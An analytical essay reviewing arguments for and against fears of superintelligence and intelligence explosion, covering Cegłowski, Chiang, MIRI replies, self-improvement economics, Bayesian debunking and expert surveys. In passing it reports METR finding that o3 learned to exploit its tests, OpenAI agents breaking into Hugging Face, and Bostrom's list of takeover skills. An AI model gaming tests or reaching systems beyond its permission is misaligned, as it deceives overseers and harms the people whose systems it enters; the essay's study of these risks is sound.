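Cegłowski complains that "general intelligence" can mean reasoning like a human, designing AI, understanding people, using language or predicting the future. He is especially suspicious of the idea that intelligence is like the speed of a computer chip, and that any mind with enough of it could imitate a less intelligent one. Without a definition, he says, we don't even know whether intelligence is a quantity that can be maximized.

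Gray denied that the argument depends on the word. Whatever makes people better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines must have evolved for some other purpose, since nobody has a part of the brain for marine engineering. Such general abilities help with planning and invention, which help in winning conflicts. Gray's version is also vague, but this matters little, since a chess program can beat someone who can't define skill at chess.

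Cegłowski compares the modern study of the mind to alchemy in the seventeenth century, when careful experimenters lacked the instruments to find out what they were dealing with. The comparison is good but worrying, because the alchemists' confusion about matter didn't make it any safer. As Cegłowski himself says, their dream of turning one element into another came true, and the same knowledge made it possible to blow up a city with two handfuls of metal.

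Cegłowski has a stronger case about measurement. People who forecast AI progress need a number for capability, and whichever one they choose will leave something out. That makes any prediction about a runaway machine less certain, including the prediction that there won't be one.

### No part to tweak

Cegłowski observed that the AI succeeding in 2016 came from engineers training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, not from complex programs rewriting themselves. He said breakthroughs depended on the data collections rather than on radical advances in algorithms. The trained networks were also opaque, so the only way to keep adjusting them was to retrain them on even more data.

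Much of this has held up. Companies built language models by training networks on enormous amounts of text, and the models are still hard to interpret. Gray hardly contested the point. He said it was worth preparing for smarter-than-human AI even if it was a long way off, and added in brackets that Cegłowski might be wrong.

Cegłowski underrated algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. AlphaGo Zero showed that human data was also less essential than he thought, at least for games.

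MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answers another sceptic, the AI researcher François Chollet. It remarks that Go programs had improved impressively fast without anything like a "seed AI", a program designed to improve itself. Cegłowski could take this as confirmation that progress comes from ordinary engineering, but it also means that disproving self-improvement would not rule out a sudden jump in ability.

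Cegłowski used the opacity of trained networks as a reason not to worry about runaway improvement, but it is also a reason to worry about whether anyone could check what an advanced system was trying to do. If a machine can't find the part of its network that makes it clever, its developers can't easily find the part that holds its goals.

Cegłowski's argument from brain surgery is that he can't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the procedure until he is the greatest neurosurgeon in history. Brains are too highly interconnected for that, and he expects the same of AI. But a sudden takeoff would require a feature that a machine could improve repeatedly to get better at improving itself.

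Gray answered that this is an obvious way machines might differ from people. A program that finds a more efficient way to do the arithmetic in a neural network can install the change, restart and work faster. It can also build a "child" program that already has the improvement.

Developers have since taken something like the second route. Models help to write the software that trains their successors, so they don't need to work out which parts of their own networks to change. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it added to its own software, although The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a higher figure. Anthropic later estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models as judges for that estimate, and a high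 figure is good publicity for its product.

Cegłowski's worry about connections also applies to a research laboratory, whose parts depend on one another. The Next Web reports that Claude produced code so quickly at Anthropic that human review became the constraint. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each require 50 units of resources, and AI cuts the requirement for one of them a hundredfold. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, slightly less than a twofold gain. Another hundredfold improvement to the same process would save less than half a unit. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others. They call the result a growth spurt, a burst of progress that stalls unless AI also starts to speed up the slow parts.

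### Learning and working alone

Cegłowski cites childhood as evidence that no mind arrives fully formed. Children need years among other people before they can think well, and more intelligent animals take longer to grow up. An AI might learn faster, but it would have to observe a world in which things take seconds or longer to happen, and at first it would have only humans to learn from. He predicts that people would have to look after it for decades.

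Gray replied that a machine can have many people's experience at once. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has 100,000 appointments. Gray estimated that Britain's National Health Service handles that many in 3.6 hours, so a system trained on one year of the service's records would have the equivalent of fifty thousand years of practice.

Gray has turned out to be right about anything that people have already written down, because language models learned it from text without needing a childhood. But text doesn't contain the results of experiments that nobody has done. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing power on the final training of its models and the rest on experiments. A very fast thinker would still have to wait for those experiments to finish, and experiments in medicine or engineering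 might take much longer.

Olsen summarizes Chiang's 2021 *New Yorker* essay on the intelligence explosion, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". One idea Chiang disputes is that each level of intelligence is enough to build the next. He asks why we should expect a person with an IQ of 300, if one existed, to know how to raise somebody's IQ from 300 to 350.

The blog essay *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* objects that the step is too big. A teacher with an IQ of 300 might well produce a student with an IQ of 301, and fifty such steps would lead to 350. But this argument assumes that each step is as easy as the last. If the first step added one point, the second half a point, the third a quarter, and so on, the students' IQs would never pass 302.

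Chiang also doubts that intelligent systems have hidden "knobs" that someone could turn up without understanding how the system works. He imagines a program as capable as an average human programmer, running a hundred times faster for a year. He compares this to locking an ordinary programmer in a room for a century with a single assignment, and sees little reason to expect a breakthrough.

The blog's answer is that computing power has been such a knob for AI all along. Developers can train a larger network without understanding what happens inside it, whereas people cannot attach a second brain to their own. This is the essay's best point against Chiang, and it agrees with what Cegłowski said about AI in practice. It applies less clearly to self-improvement, because people have been turning the knob by buying chips, and a program locked in a room with a fixed supply of chips could not turn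 it very far.

Chiang argues that recursive self-improvement happens to humanity as a whole and not to individuals, a view that *Until Its Time Comes*, a blog post, mostly shares. Cegłowski had made the same point with the castaways of the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, who can't build a boat even though one of them is a brilliant professor. He says that if you stranded Intel's best chip designers on a desert island, it would be centuries before they made another chip.

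Gray thought the opposite was true, because a rack of servers could hold whole villages of Einsteins, who would start with everything humanity has written and share each new insight immediately. This answers the objection about the isolated professor, but not the one about chip designers without a factory. The Einsteins would still depend on mines, power stations and chip plants that people run, and would be in serious trouble if these stopped.

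The limitation is real, but it protects people only from an isolated machine. A company's model operates within society, and the better it works, the more money customers and investors give its owner to buy chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a second feedback loop, slower than the one in which models improve algorithms.

### A calculation for AI

A reader on Hacker News complained that nobody can do for AI what the physicists of 1945 did for the atomic bomb. Cunningham and colleagues have attempted such a calculation. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if better AI would keep speeding up AI progress even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed supply of chips. In their basic calculation, this depends on the product of three quantities:

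- how much algorithms improve when research effort increases
- how much research effort increases when models become more capable
- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve.

If the product is greater than one, each round of progress makes the next one faster. If it is less than one, progress slows unless people keep adding researchers and chips.

Cunningham and colleagues put the first quantity at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources going into research have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which gives each model a single score, and on that scale the third quantity is about 6.5. The second would therefore have to be at least 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate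 from what engineers say about their own productivity that the real figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived.

Suppose somebody makes algorithms 10 per cent more efficient. Models then score about 0.6 of a point higher, which makes research 5 to 6 per cent more productive and eventually improves algorithms by roughly another 5 to 6 per cent. The next round adds roughly 3 per cent, and the one after that less than 2. The total gain levels off at about 24 per cent. AI can therefore speed up its own development considerably without setting off an intelligence explosion.

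So machines that can design better machines would not necessarily lead to Good's intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that new ideas may become harder to find, or that people, data or computing power may run short. Chiang and Cegłowski were right to object to the missing step, but that doesn't make the explosion impossible. The 9 per cent figure seems to be rising, and the paper does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

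The result is also much less certain than the physicists'. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely, and the highest that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year, rather than the threefold used here. If that is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 7, below today's 9 per cent. However, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. This may mean that research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, in which case each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold is higher.

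The 9 per cent figure depends largely on people's impressions. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported about 4 times for its own staff with Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues call such numbers hard to interpret and trust the upward trend more than the size of the gains. They would like companies to publish how much they spend on people, chips and experiments, which would resolve much of the uncertainty.

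One of Gray's two beliefs, that doubling could take only weeks, looks too strong so far. If the efficiency of algorithms triples every year, it doubles about every seven and a half months, and even a tenfold yearly gain means doubling every three and a half months. But Gray was describing what a future machine could do, so today's rates don't refute him.

The paper also makes Chiang's remark about AlphaGo Zero and scrambled eggs more precise. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities could improve rapidly while broad ones lagged behind, because a computer can immediately check whether a program runs faster but can't check a business plan or an omelette as easily. AI would then be excellent at mathematics and programming but still bad at cooking.

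A system that excelled only at programming would be a strange kind of superintelligence, and perhaps not one at all by the definition that Bostrom's critics and defenders share. It might still be dangerous, because it could break into computers and hire people to do what it couldn't do itself.

### Slavic pessimism

Cegłowski's argument about the people who make AI is the one most likely to appeal to people who build software. "We can't build anything right", he says, not even a secure webcam. He also cites Ethereum, an attempt to turn contract law into computer code, where someone immediately exploited a design flaw to drain tens of millions of dollars. He asks how the same industry is supposed to solve ethics and write it into a machine that will rewrite itself thousands of times, when the industry may get only one chance.

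This is an excellent objection to that plan, and Gray accepted it as "a good reason not to try to do that". He wanted researchers to avoid having to solve ethics or get everything right the first time. They could give machines limited tasks, design them to accept correction, and find ways to limit their side effects. People could also build these safeguards badly, but a mistake is easier to survive if the machine accepts correction.

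The argument is a reason not to fear superintelligence only if incompetence makes the machine weak. Bad engineering could do that, since a program that kept modifying itself might introduce a fault and crash long before it threatened anyone. But Bostrom's paperclip story also begins with bad engineering, and the machine in it is still powerful enough to be dangerous.

Cegłowski's examples are of this second kind. An insecure webcam still takes pictures. If it didn't, its owner would return it, but the owner may never notice that strangers can watch through it, so the manufacturer hears about the first fault and not the second. AI companies likewise find out quickly when a model can't write a working program, but much more slowly when it has learned to exploit the test, as METR found o3 had. We should therefore expect a careless industry to build machines that are more capable than they are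 safe.

### The arguments in 2026

| Argument | Reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Woolly definitions: nobody can say what intelligence is | General problem-solving ability matters whatever we call it | Still standing as a criticism of forecasts, but no evidence of safety |
| Hawking's cat: a mind on a server can't make anyone do anything | It can work, hire and persuade through the internet | Overtaken |
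| Einstein's cat: even with a body, it might have to use force | People respond to words, money and threats | Undecided, since the persuasion so far was mild and faded |
| Emus: clever groups can lose to simpler creatures | The side that learns wins in the long run | Undecided |
| Actual AI: progress comes from data, and networks are opaque | Algorithms have improved greatly too | Overtaken on algorithms, still standing on data and opacity |
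| Brain surgery: a mind can't operate on itself | It can help to build its successor | Overtaken, though bottlenecks remain |
| Childhood: minds take years to develop | A machine can learn from millions of people's records | Overtaken for recorded knowledge, still standing for new experiments |
| Gilligan's Island: a lone genius can't do much | Copies can cooperate, and companies supply what they need | Still standing for a machine that is cut off |
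| Chiang on self-improvement: being clever doesn't mean knowing how to build something cleverer | More computing power helps, and models now assist with research | Undecided, with the feedback loop apparently getting stronger |
| Chiang on AlphaGo Zero: success at Go doesn't carry over to cooking | Narrow abilities may be enough to do harm | Undecided |
| Slavic pessimism: we can't build anything right | Design machines that tolerate mistakes | Still standing, mainly as a reason to worry |

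## Explaining the fear by the people who hold it

Half of Cegłowski's arguments are about the people who worry about superintelligence, the culture they belong to, and how the worry makes them behave, rather than about what a machine could do. Chiang also ends his essay with the people who worry. Both men explain where the fear comes from and treat that explanation as a reason not to share the fear.

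### Projection

Chiang rejects the cynical explanation that technology companies warn about AI to distract from their own conduct. If that were true, he argues, Mark Zuckerberg would have issued the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was "actually pretty complacent about AI". Chiang concludes that the fear is probably genuine and that it comes from the believers' own character. In his view, Bill Gates and Elon Musk expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because they took that attitude themselves. He adds that they saw nothing wrong with this strategy until it seemed that somebody else might be better at it.

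Chiang never calls this projection, but Boing Boing's *Elon Musk's fear of runaway AI* (2017) used the word in its headline the day his essay came out. He gives no evidence of how Gates or Musk reached their views, and the remark in parentheses weakens his case. Someone who has crushed his competitors knows what a more capable and equally ruthless one could do to him. Even if these men fear AI only because of their experience in business, the fear could still be justified.

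### The visitors in robes

Cegłowski makes a broader case in the talk on Idle Words. He asks his audience to imagine that people in funny robes come to the door and say that a UFO will visit Earth in two years and that everyone must prepare for "the Great Upbeaming". You question them for an hour and come away completely persuaded. On the inside view you should join them, but on the outside view you notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you conclude that they are a cult even though you can't refute them.

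Cegłowski thinks the people who fear superintelligence have much in common with these visitors. They imagine a being that knows everything and can do anything, and that is either benevolent or the Devil. They feel they must act now, and they need money. Since they expect to build this god instead of believing in one that already exists, even committed atheists can enjoy the comforts of faith. He counts four routes to immortality in their ideas. A friendly AI might keep your body young, copy your brain into a computer, or reconstruct you after death from other people's memories. If the world is a computer simulation, whoever runs it might also restore you from a backup.

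He also objects to the scale of the ambition. In one passage of Bostrom's book, each happy future life counts as one teardrop of joy, and the tears fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. Cegłowski calls this a heavy thing to lay on a twenty-year-old developer. With so much at stake, working on malaria or poverty looks irrational, and even a tiny chance of affecting the outcome can justify very strange behaviour. He says the result is an industry full of rich men who think they are Batman and don't want a supporting role.

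In his reply for MIRI, Gray addresses these points one by one. Religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, he says, and you have to look at the arguments and results to tell them apart. Strange beliefs often occur together, but someone might take AI alignment seriously and still think molecular nanotechnology will never work. Gray also imagines the plant scientist Norman Borlaug predicting that he would save a billion lives. Anyone who took the outside view would have dismissed him, since almost no one in history could truthfully make that claim.

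The four routes to immortality are Cegłowski's best evidence, because people want to live forever and we should be suspicious of beliefs that promise them what they want. But this is a reason to distrust people who expect a kind superintelligence, not people who fear an outcome they don't want. The fear more closely resembles the beliefs of the many people throughout history who expected the world to end soon. Gray concedes that most of them were wrong and that many harmed themselves by acting on the belief. Their record is a good reason to start with a low estimate of any such danger, though it could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would survive to record it.

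### What the belief does to people

Cegłowski also accuses believers in Silicon Valley of "AI cosplay". Bostrom's book lists six skills that a machine would need to take over the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Cegłowski says the believers seem to be working through the same list. In 2016 he accused Sam Altman of assigning teams to reinvent cities and of secretly trying to influence the American election. He had also seen self-described rationalists call people they considered ineffective "Non Player Characters", the video game term for characters that no human controls.

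Chiang argues that people imagine a ruthless machine because they are ruthless themselves. Cegłowski argues that imagining such a machine makes people ruthless, although he thinks the influence also runs the other way and calls the whole thing a feedback loop. The difference matters because we can learn little about whether a belief is true from its effects. For example, a false rumour and an accurate warning can both start a panic in which people get hurt.

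Gray doubted that people who work on AI alignment manipulate others more than most programmers do. He added that nobody would set the nuclear security budget by how much they liked the temperament of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. That is a fair answer to the idea that bad behaviour disproves the danger. But Cegłowski also had a practical complaint, that someone who thinks a machine is about to take over the world has an excuse for trying to take it over first. Gray's reply leaves that complaint unanswered, and it would be serious even if Bostrom were right about everything.

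### What a debunking argument can prove

Chiang's explanation is a debunking argument, an argument that a belief deserves less trust because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. If a friend tells you it will rain tomorrow and you learn that he decided this by tossing a coin, you stop treating his opinion as a forecast, but you don't conclude that tomorrow will be dry.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far such an argument can go. Say you think there is a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence is a serious danger, and then you learn that many technologists fear it. The new estimate depends on how likely they would be to hold this fear if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not:

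P(danger, given the fear) = 0.1 × P(fear, if real) / [0.1 × P(fear, if real) + 0.9 × P(fear, if not)]

If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the result is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.54), or about 13 per cent. The technologists' fear is weak evidence, because they would probably be afraid in either case. If projection makes the two probabilities equal, the fear is no evidence and the estimate stays at 10 per cent.

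Projection doesn't have to be so thorough. Suppose that without it, technologists would be afraid with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not. If projection frightens half of those who would otherwise have been calm, the probabilities rise to 0.8 and 0.6.

| How technologists come to be afraid | Chance of fear if the danger is real | Chance of fear if it is not | New estimate of the danger |
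|---|---|---|---|
| Through evidence and argument only | 0.6 | 0.2 | 25% |
| Projection also frightens half of the rest | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% |
| Projection frightens everyone | 1 | 1 | 10% |

So even if Chiang's argument succeeded completely, it would only cancel the technologists' testimony as evidence. To bring the estimate below 10 per cent, he would have to show that technologists are more likely to fear a danger when it is imaginary than when it is real, and nothing in his essay suggests that they are. If their probability of fearing a danger were 0.6 when it is real and 0.8 when it is imaginary, the estimate would fall to about 8 per cent.

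The original 10 per cent has to come from somewhere else, such as Bostrom's arguments and the objections to them. A reader who accepts everything Chiang says about projection should keep the estimate they started with, whether it was 1 per cent or 50.

Under Bayes' rule, it also matters whether believers influence one another. If five people came to fear the danger independently, each with the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, they would raise the estimate from 10 per cent to about 32. If four of them adopted the fear from the fifth, the estimate would rise only to about 13. Cegłowski's description of a movement whose members speak in unison is relevant because a thousand believers who have all read the same book may provide little more evidence than one.

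### Black holes and bad husbands

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, criticized Chiang on Slate Star Codex for diagnosing an entire region of California with projection. He says he is very reluctant to conclude that a patient is projecting unless he knows the patient very well, because people so often use the idea to dismiss a real concern. In his example, a woman says that her husband hates their children. An amateur therapist suggests that she unconsciously hates them herself and finds it more comfortable to blame him, and is then shocked to discover that the husband has been abusing the children.

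Alexander then shows how easy the method is by applying it to physics and biology. In his parody, superstar physicists like Einstein help science departments suck up the money that should go to the arts and humanities, so when Einstein imagines outer space, he thinks of super-stars that suck up everything around them. Nuclear physicists believed in chain reactions because they were living in one, in which a discovery by Enrico Fermi led to a letter from Szilárd to President Roosevelt, then to a weapons project, and finally to the destruction of two cities. Watson and Crick decided that DNA consists of two intertwined strands because they worked closely together.

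All three theories are true. If anyone can find a resemblance like this between scientists and a correct theory, finding one between technologists and their fear is no evidence that the fear is mistaken. In Bayesian terms, the resemblance is about equally likely whether the fear is correct or mistaken.

Alexander's last comparison is with Hollywood, where many film stars warn about global warming and sexual harassment had recently been exposed as widespread. A writer could ignore the climate scientists, connect the stars' warnings to their colleagues' behaviour, and conclude that the real problem is Hollywood. Alexander says this sounds sillier than Chiang's essay only because we already know that global warming is real.

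The comparison shows what is wrong with the form of the argument, but it makes the case for AI risk look stronger than it was, because climate scientists had decades of measurements in 2018 and nobody had measurements of a superintelligence. A commenter called Not A Random Name distrusted the whole post because it kept replacing Chiang's argument with a silly one and refuting that instead. He added that Chiang might be right about AI for other reasons. Alexander told another reader that he would answer an argument about AI itself if Chiang "gets around to making" one.

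### When nobody can check the argument

Gray's general reply to the outside view is that argument "screens off" authority. If a stranger says that a bridge is about to collapse, it matters at first whether he is an engineer or a drunk. Once he has shown you the crack and you have measured it, who he is hardly matters. Gray agrees that seeming crankish is some evidence against an idea, but thinks it matters much less once you have heard the reasons for the idea.

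He argues that a useful argument should work better against false claims than against true ones. You can insult a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 as easily as one who says that 2 + 2 = 5, but showing that a claim implies 0 = 1 works only against the second clown. The observation that AI researchers are odd people fails this test, because it can be made just as easily whether their claims are true or false.

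Cegłowski answers with an argument from an earlier essay by Alexander himself. As a young man, Alexander read alternative histories by crackpots. Each one convinced him, then the rebuttal convinced him, and so on. The histories contradicted one another, so most had to be wrong, and he decided that in this field he couldn't trust his sense of being convinced. Cegłowski applies this to the believers in superintelligence, many of whom are "freakishly smart" and can out-argue anyone.

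Gray's reply assumes that listeners can tell a good argument from a bad one. Suppose a brilliant speaker would convince you 90 per cent of the time when he is right and 80 per cent of the time when he is wrong. If you gave his claim a 10 per cent chance before he spoke, being convinced should raise that only to about 11 per cent. The character of the speaker and his friends is then legitimate evidence, because it may help you guess how well they check their reasoning. Long arguments make the problem worse. If a conclusion depends on ten independent steps and each is 90 per cent likely, the chance that they all hold is only about 35 per cent.

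The same caution applies to the critics. Cegłowski's talk is also very persuasive, and listeners who have learned to distrust clever speakers have no reason to trust him more because he tells jokes.

The weight the outside view deserves therefore depends on how much of the case people can test. Cegłowski raised this problem when he compared AI risk to string theory. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made a similar point in September 2026. She told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that scientific claims need falsifiability "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Believers had put precise odds on human extinction within a decade without saying in much detail how it would happen.

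Khlaaf is right about those odds, which nobody can check in advance. But researchers can now test some of the earlier steps, such as whether a model will ignore what its user wants even when it understands the request. METR's results with o3 don't depend on what one thinks of METR's staff. As such evidence accumulates, the outside view should count for less on the steps that have been tested and as much as before on the rest.

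### Where the fear came from

To call the fear a projection is to make a claim about its cause, so we can compare that claim with history. If the fear is a portrait of Silicon Valley, it should have been rare before Silicon Valley existed.

In 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than living things and would one day rule people as people rule animals. He recommended an immediate war to the death against the machines. Alan Turing mentioned Butler in a 1951 lecture, and said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

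Chiang could reply that these examples are too broad. Butler was half joking, he lived in an industrial empire, and his machines would keep people much as farmers keep livestock. Neither he nor Turing imagined a machine that destroys everything to achieve one trivial goal, which is the scenario Chiang's claim is about. Wiener's warning is closer, since his machine does harm by carrying out its instructions.

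The most awkward example comes from Stanisław Lem, whose novels Cegłowski prescribed as a cure for the fear. Gray found a passage in *The Investigation* (1959) where a character describes two rival powers, on either side of an ocean, that build larger and larger computers to plan their strategy. Parliaments stop debating the machines' requests because any delay would give the other side a lead. The character says the first thing such a machine will demand is its own expansion. Lem, writing in communist Poland, was describing what is now called instrumental convergence. The pressure comes from an arms race, so the scenario doesn't require a market or a start-up. Gray notes that Lem may not have believed it himself.

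Alexander traces the modern theory to Bostrom, who was at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and Stephen Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did. The philosopher Émile Torres, one of the movement's harshest critics, gives dates that support Alexander. In the reference entry *TESCREAL*, Torres traces the movement to the early 1990s and says that it became enormously influential in Silicon Valley from about 2015.

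But being based at Oxford doesn't prove much about Bostrom's culture. In a public conversation published as Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres says that in the 1990s Bostrom took part in Extropianism, the first organized movement to promote transforming human beings through technology. So the theory came from a small subculture with strong views about the future. That fits Cegłowski's account of a movement better than Chiang's account of ruthless businessmen.

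### Who holds it now

Projection also implies that people outside the technology business should be less afraid. The best evidence is a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the latest survey was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues the year before. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 of the replies were usable.

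In one question, the researchers asked how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. When they pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or higher, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or higher. Portfolio adds that employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which the researchers collected addresses. Although this would be a drawback for most purposes, it is useful here because the respondents are mostly researchers outside the companies that Chiang blames.

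The figures have two weaknesses. Worried people may have been more likely to reply, and such self-selection can have large effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to an audience at Harvard and got a mean of 50.5 per cent before the event started. Answers also depend on the wording. When AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the estimate was 2042. When it asked the similar-sounding question of when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the estimate was 2098. The 10 per cent figure is good enough to show that the fear is common among researchers, but not to measure the danger.

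Two of the most famous academics in the field share the fear. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, though he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes both him and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio has compared the present course to "playing Russian roulette with humanity". Hinton worked for Google for a decade, so he is not entirely an outsider to Silicon Valley, but neither man made his name by destroying competitors.

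People inside the companies are afraid too. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Chiang was evidently right that the fear is sincere. But Hubinger's job is to align AI systems with human values, so he is unlikely to be someone who can't imagine moderation.

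The timing of the fear is also hard to explain as projection. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey doubled from 5 to 10 per cent between 2023 and 2024. Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article, says that the "doomers" seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026. Then OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and other companies admitted to similar incidents. In September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). By November more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving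 systems and catastrophic risk*).

Technologists' characters presumably changed much less in three years than AI did. A fear that grows when AI becomes more capable or does damage is partly a response to AI. Fashion may also have contributed, since people worry more about something when everyone around them is talking about it.

Finally, projection implies that the most aggressive capitalists should be the most afraid. Chiang uses Zuckerberg's complacency to show that the fear is not a ploy, but it counts against projection just as much, because Facebook is one of Chiang's main examples of a company that sacrifices the rest of the world for its own gain. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is a clearer counterexample. Ozy Brennan writes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who want to delay it have blood on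 their hands.

Of the four billionaires, Musk and Gates are afraid, and Zuckerberg and Andreessen are not. Chiang could reply that Andreessen also projects but likes what he sees. Projection could then produce either fear or enthusiasm, so it wouldn't explain why anyone is afraid. It may partly explain why Musk imagines a machine that grows strawberries without limit, but do very little to explain why Hinton and Bengio worry.

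### The "TESCREAL" ideologies

Cegłowski's comparison with religion can cover both the fearful and the enthusiastic, because his believers expect either a god or a devil. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru turned this idea into a piece of intellectual history. In a 2024 paper they asked why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Their answer was a group of overlapping ideologies that they named TESCREAL:

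- Transhumanism: people should use technology to improve themselves radically
- Extropianism: the organized transhumanist movement of the 1990s
- Singularitarianism: superhuman intelligence is coming and will change everything
- Cosmism: humanity's successors should spread into space and re-engineer the universe
- Rationalism: people should train themselves to think and decide better
- Effective Altruism: people should use evidence and reason to do the most good
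- Longtermism: the effects of our actions on the far future matter enormously.

Torres told Truthdig that the acronym began as a way to save space, because the draft kept repeating that someone like Bostrom belonged to one of these movements, had helped found another and shared offices with a third. Torres had been a longtermist for many years. Gebru, who studies bias in AI systems, first heard these ideas more than ten years earlier, when an acquaintance told her that even a tiny chance of a murderous superintelligence made AI the most important thing to work on. She found this ridiculous. She wrote the paper after people with such views began funding and running the largest AI companies, and she felt this kept her from doing her own work.

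The paper's most controversial claim is that the goal of building AGI comes from "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century", an argument quoted in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded. According to Torres, the early eugenicists wanted to change who had children, and some of them developed transhumanism by asking why they should stop at perfecting humanity when they could go beyond it. Torres adds that from the 1970s onwards, genetic engineering and later technologies offered new ways to do this within a single generation. Gebru and Torres argue that racist and sexist attitudes survive in the movement, and that its members use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

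They also make a technical point that doesn't depend on this history and that Bostrom's followers could fully accept. According to an abstract on the Center for Genetics and Society's site, engineers can test a system built for a specific application, but nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety.

This account is much better supported than Chiang's. It names people, texts, institutions and funding sources, and history is the right kind of evidence for its claim about what motivates AI companies. That history is weaker evidence about whether the machines are dangerous. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, for example, were leading eugenicists who also developed the statistics of correlation, and people don't reject those statistics because of the two men's opinions of the poor.

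According to Torres, the movement's "doomers" and "accelerationists" want the same future, in which people become digital, live forever and colonize space, and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone. If that is right, the ideology explains both sides' belief that AGI is possible and will transform the world, but not why only one side is frightened.

Brennan accepts the part about shared assumptions and illustrates it with American politics. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats, who seem to disagree about everything, both believe in elections and free speech. Similarly, Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are nothing special and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan thinks the acronym helps confused outsiders see this.

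Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Unlike Gebru's acquaintance, they generally don't rely on minuscule probabilities. People who reorganize their lives around AI risk mostly expect powerful AI well before 2100 and think the danger is substantial. So the disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might wipe out humanity in 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, whatever either thinks about people in the distant future.

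Brennan also quotes Torres as writing that if technology continues to develop at the current rate, a global catastrophe is almost certainly "a matter of when rather than if". Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres rejects the whole TESCREAL programme and still expects advanced technology to end in disaster, which is useful evidence about where the fear comes from.

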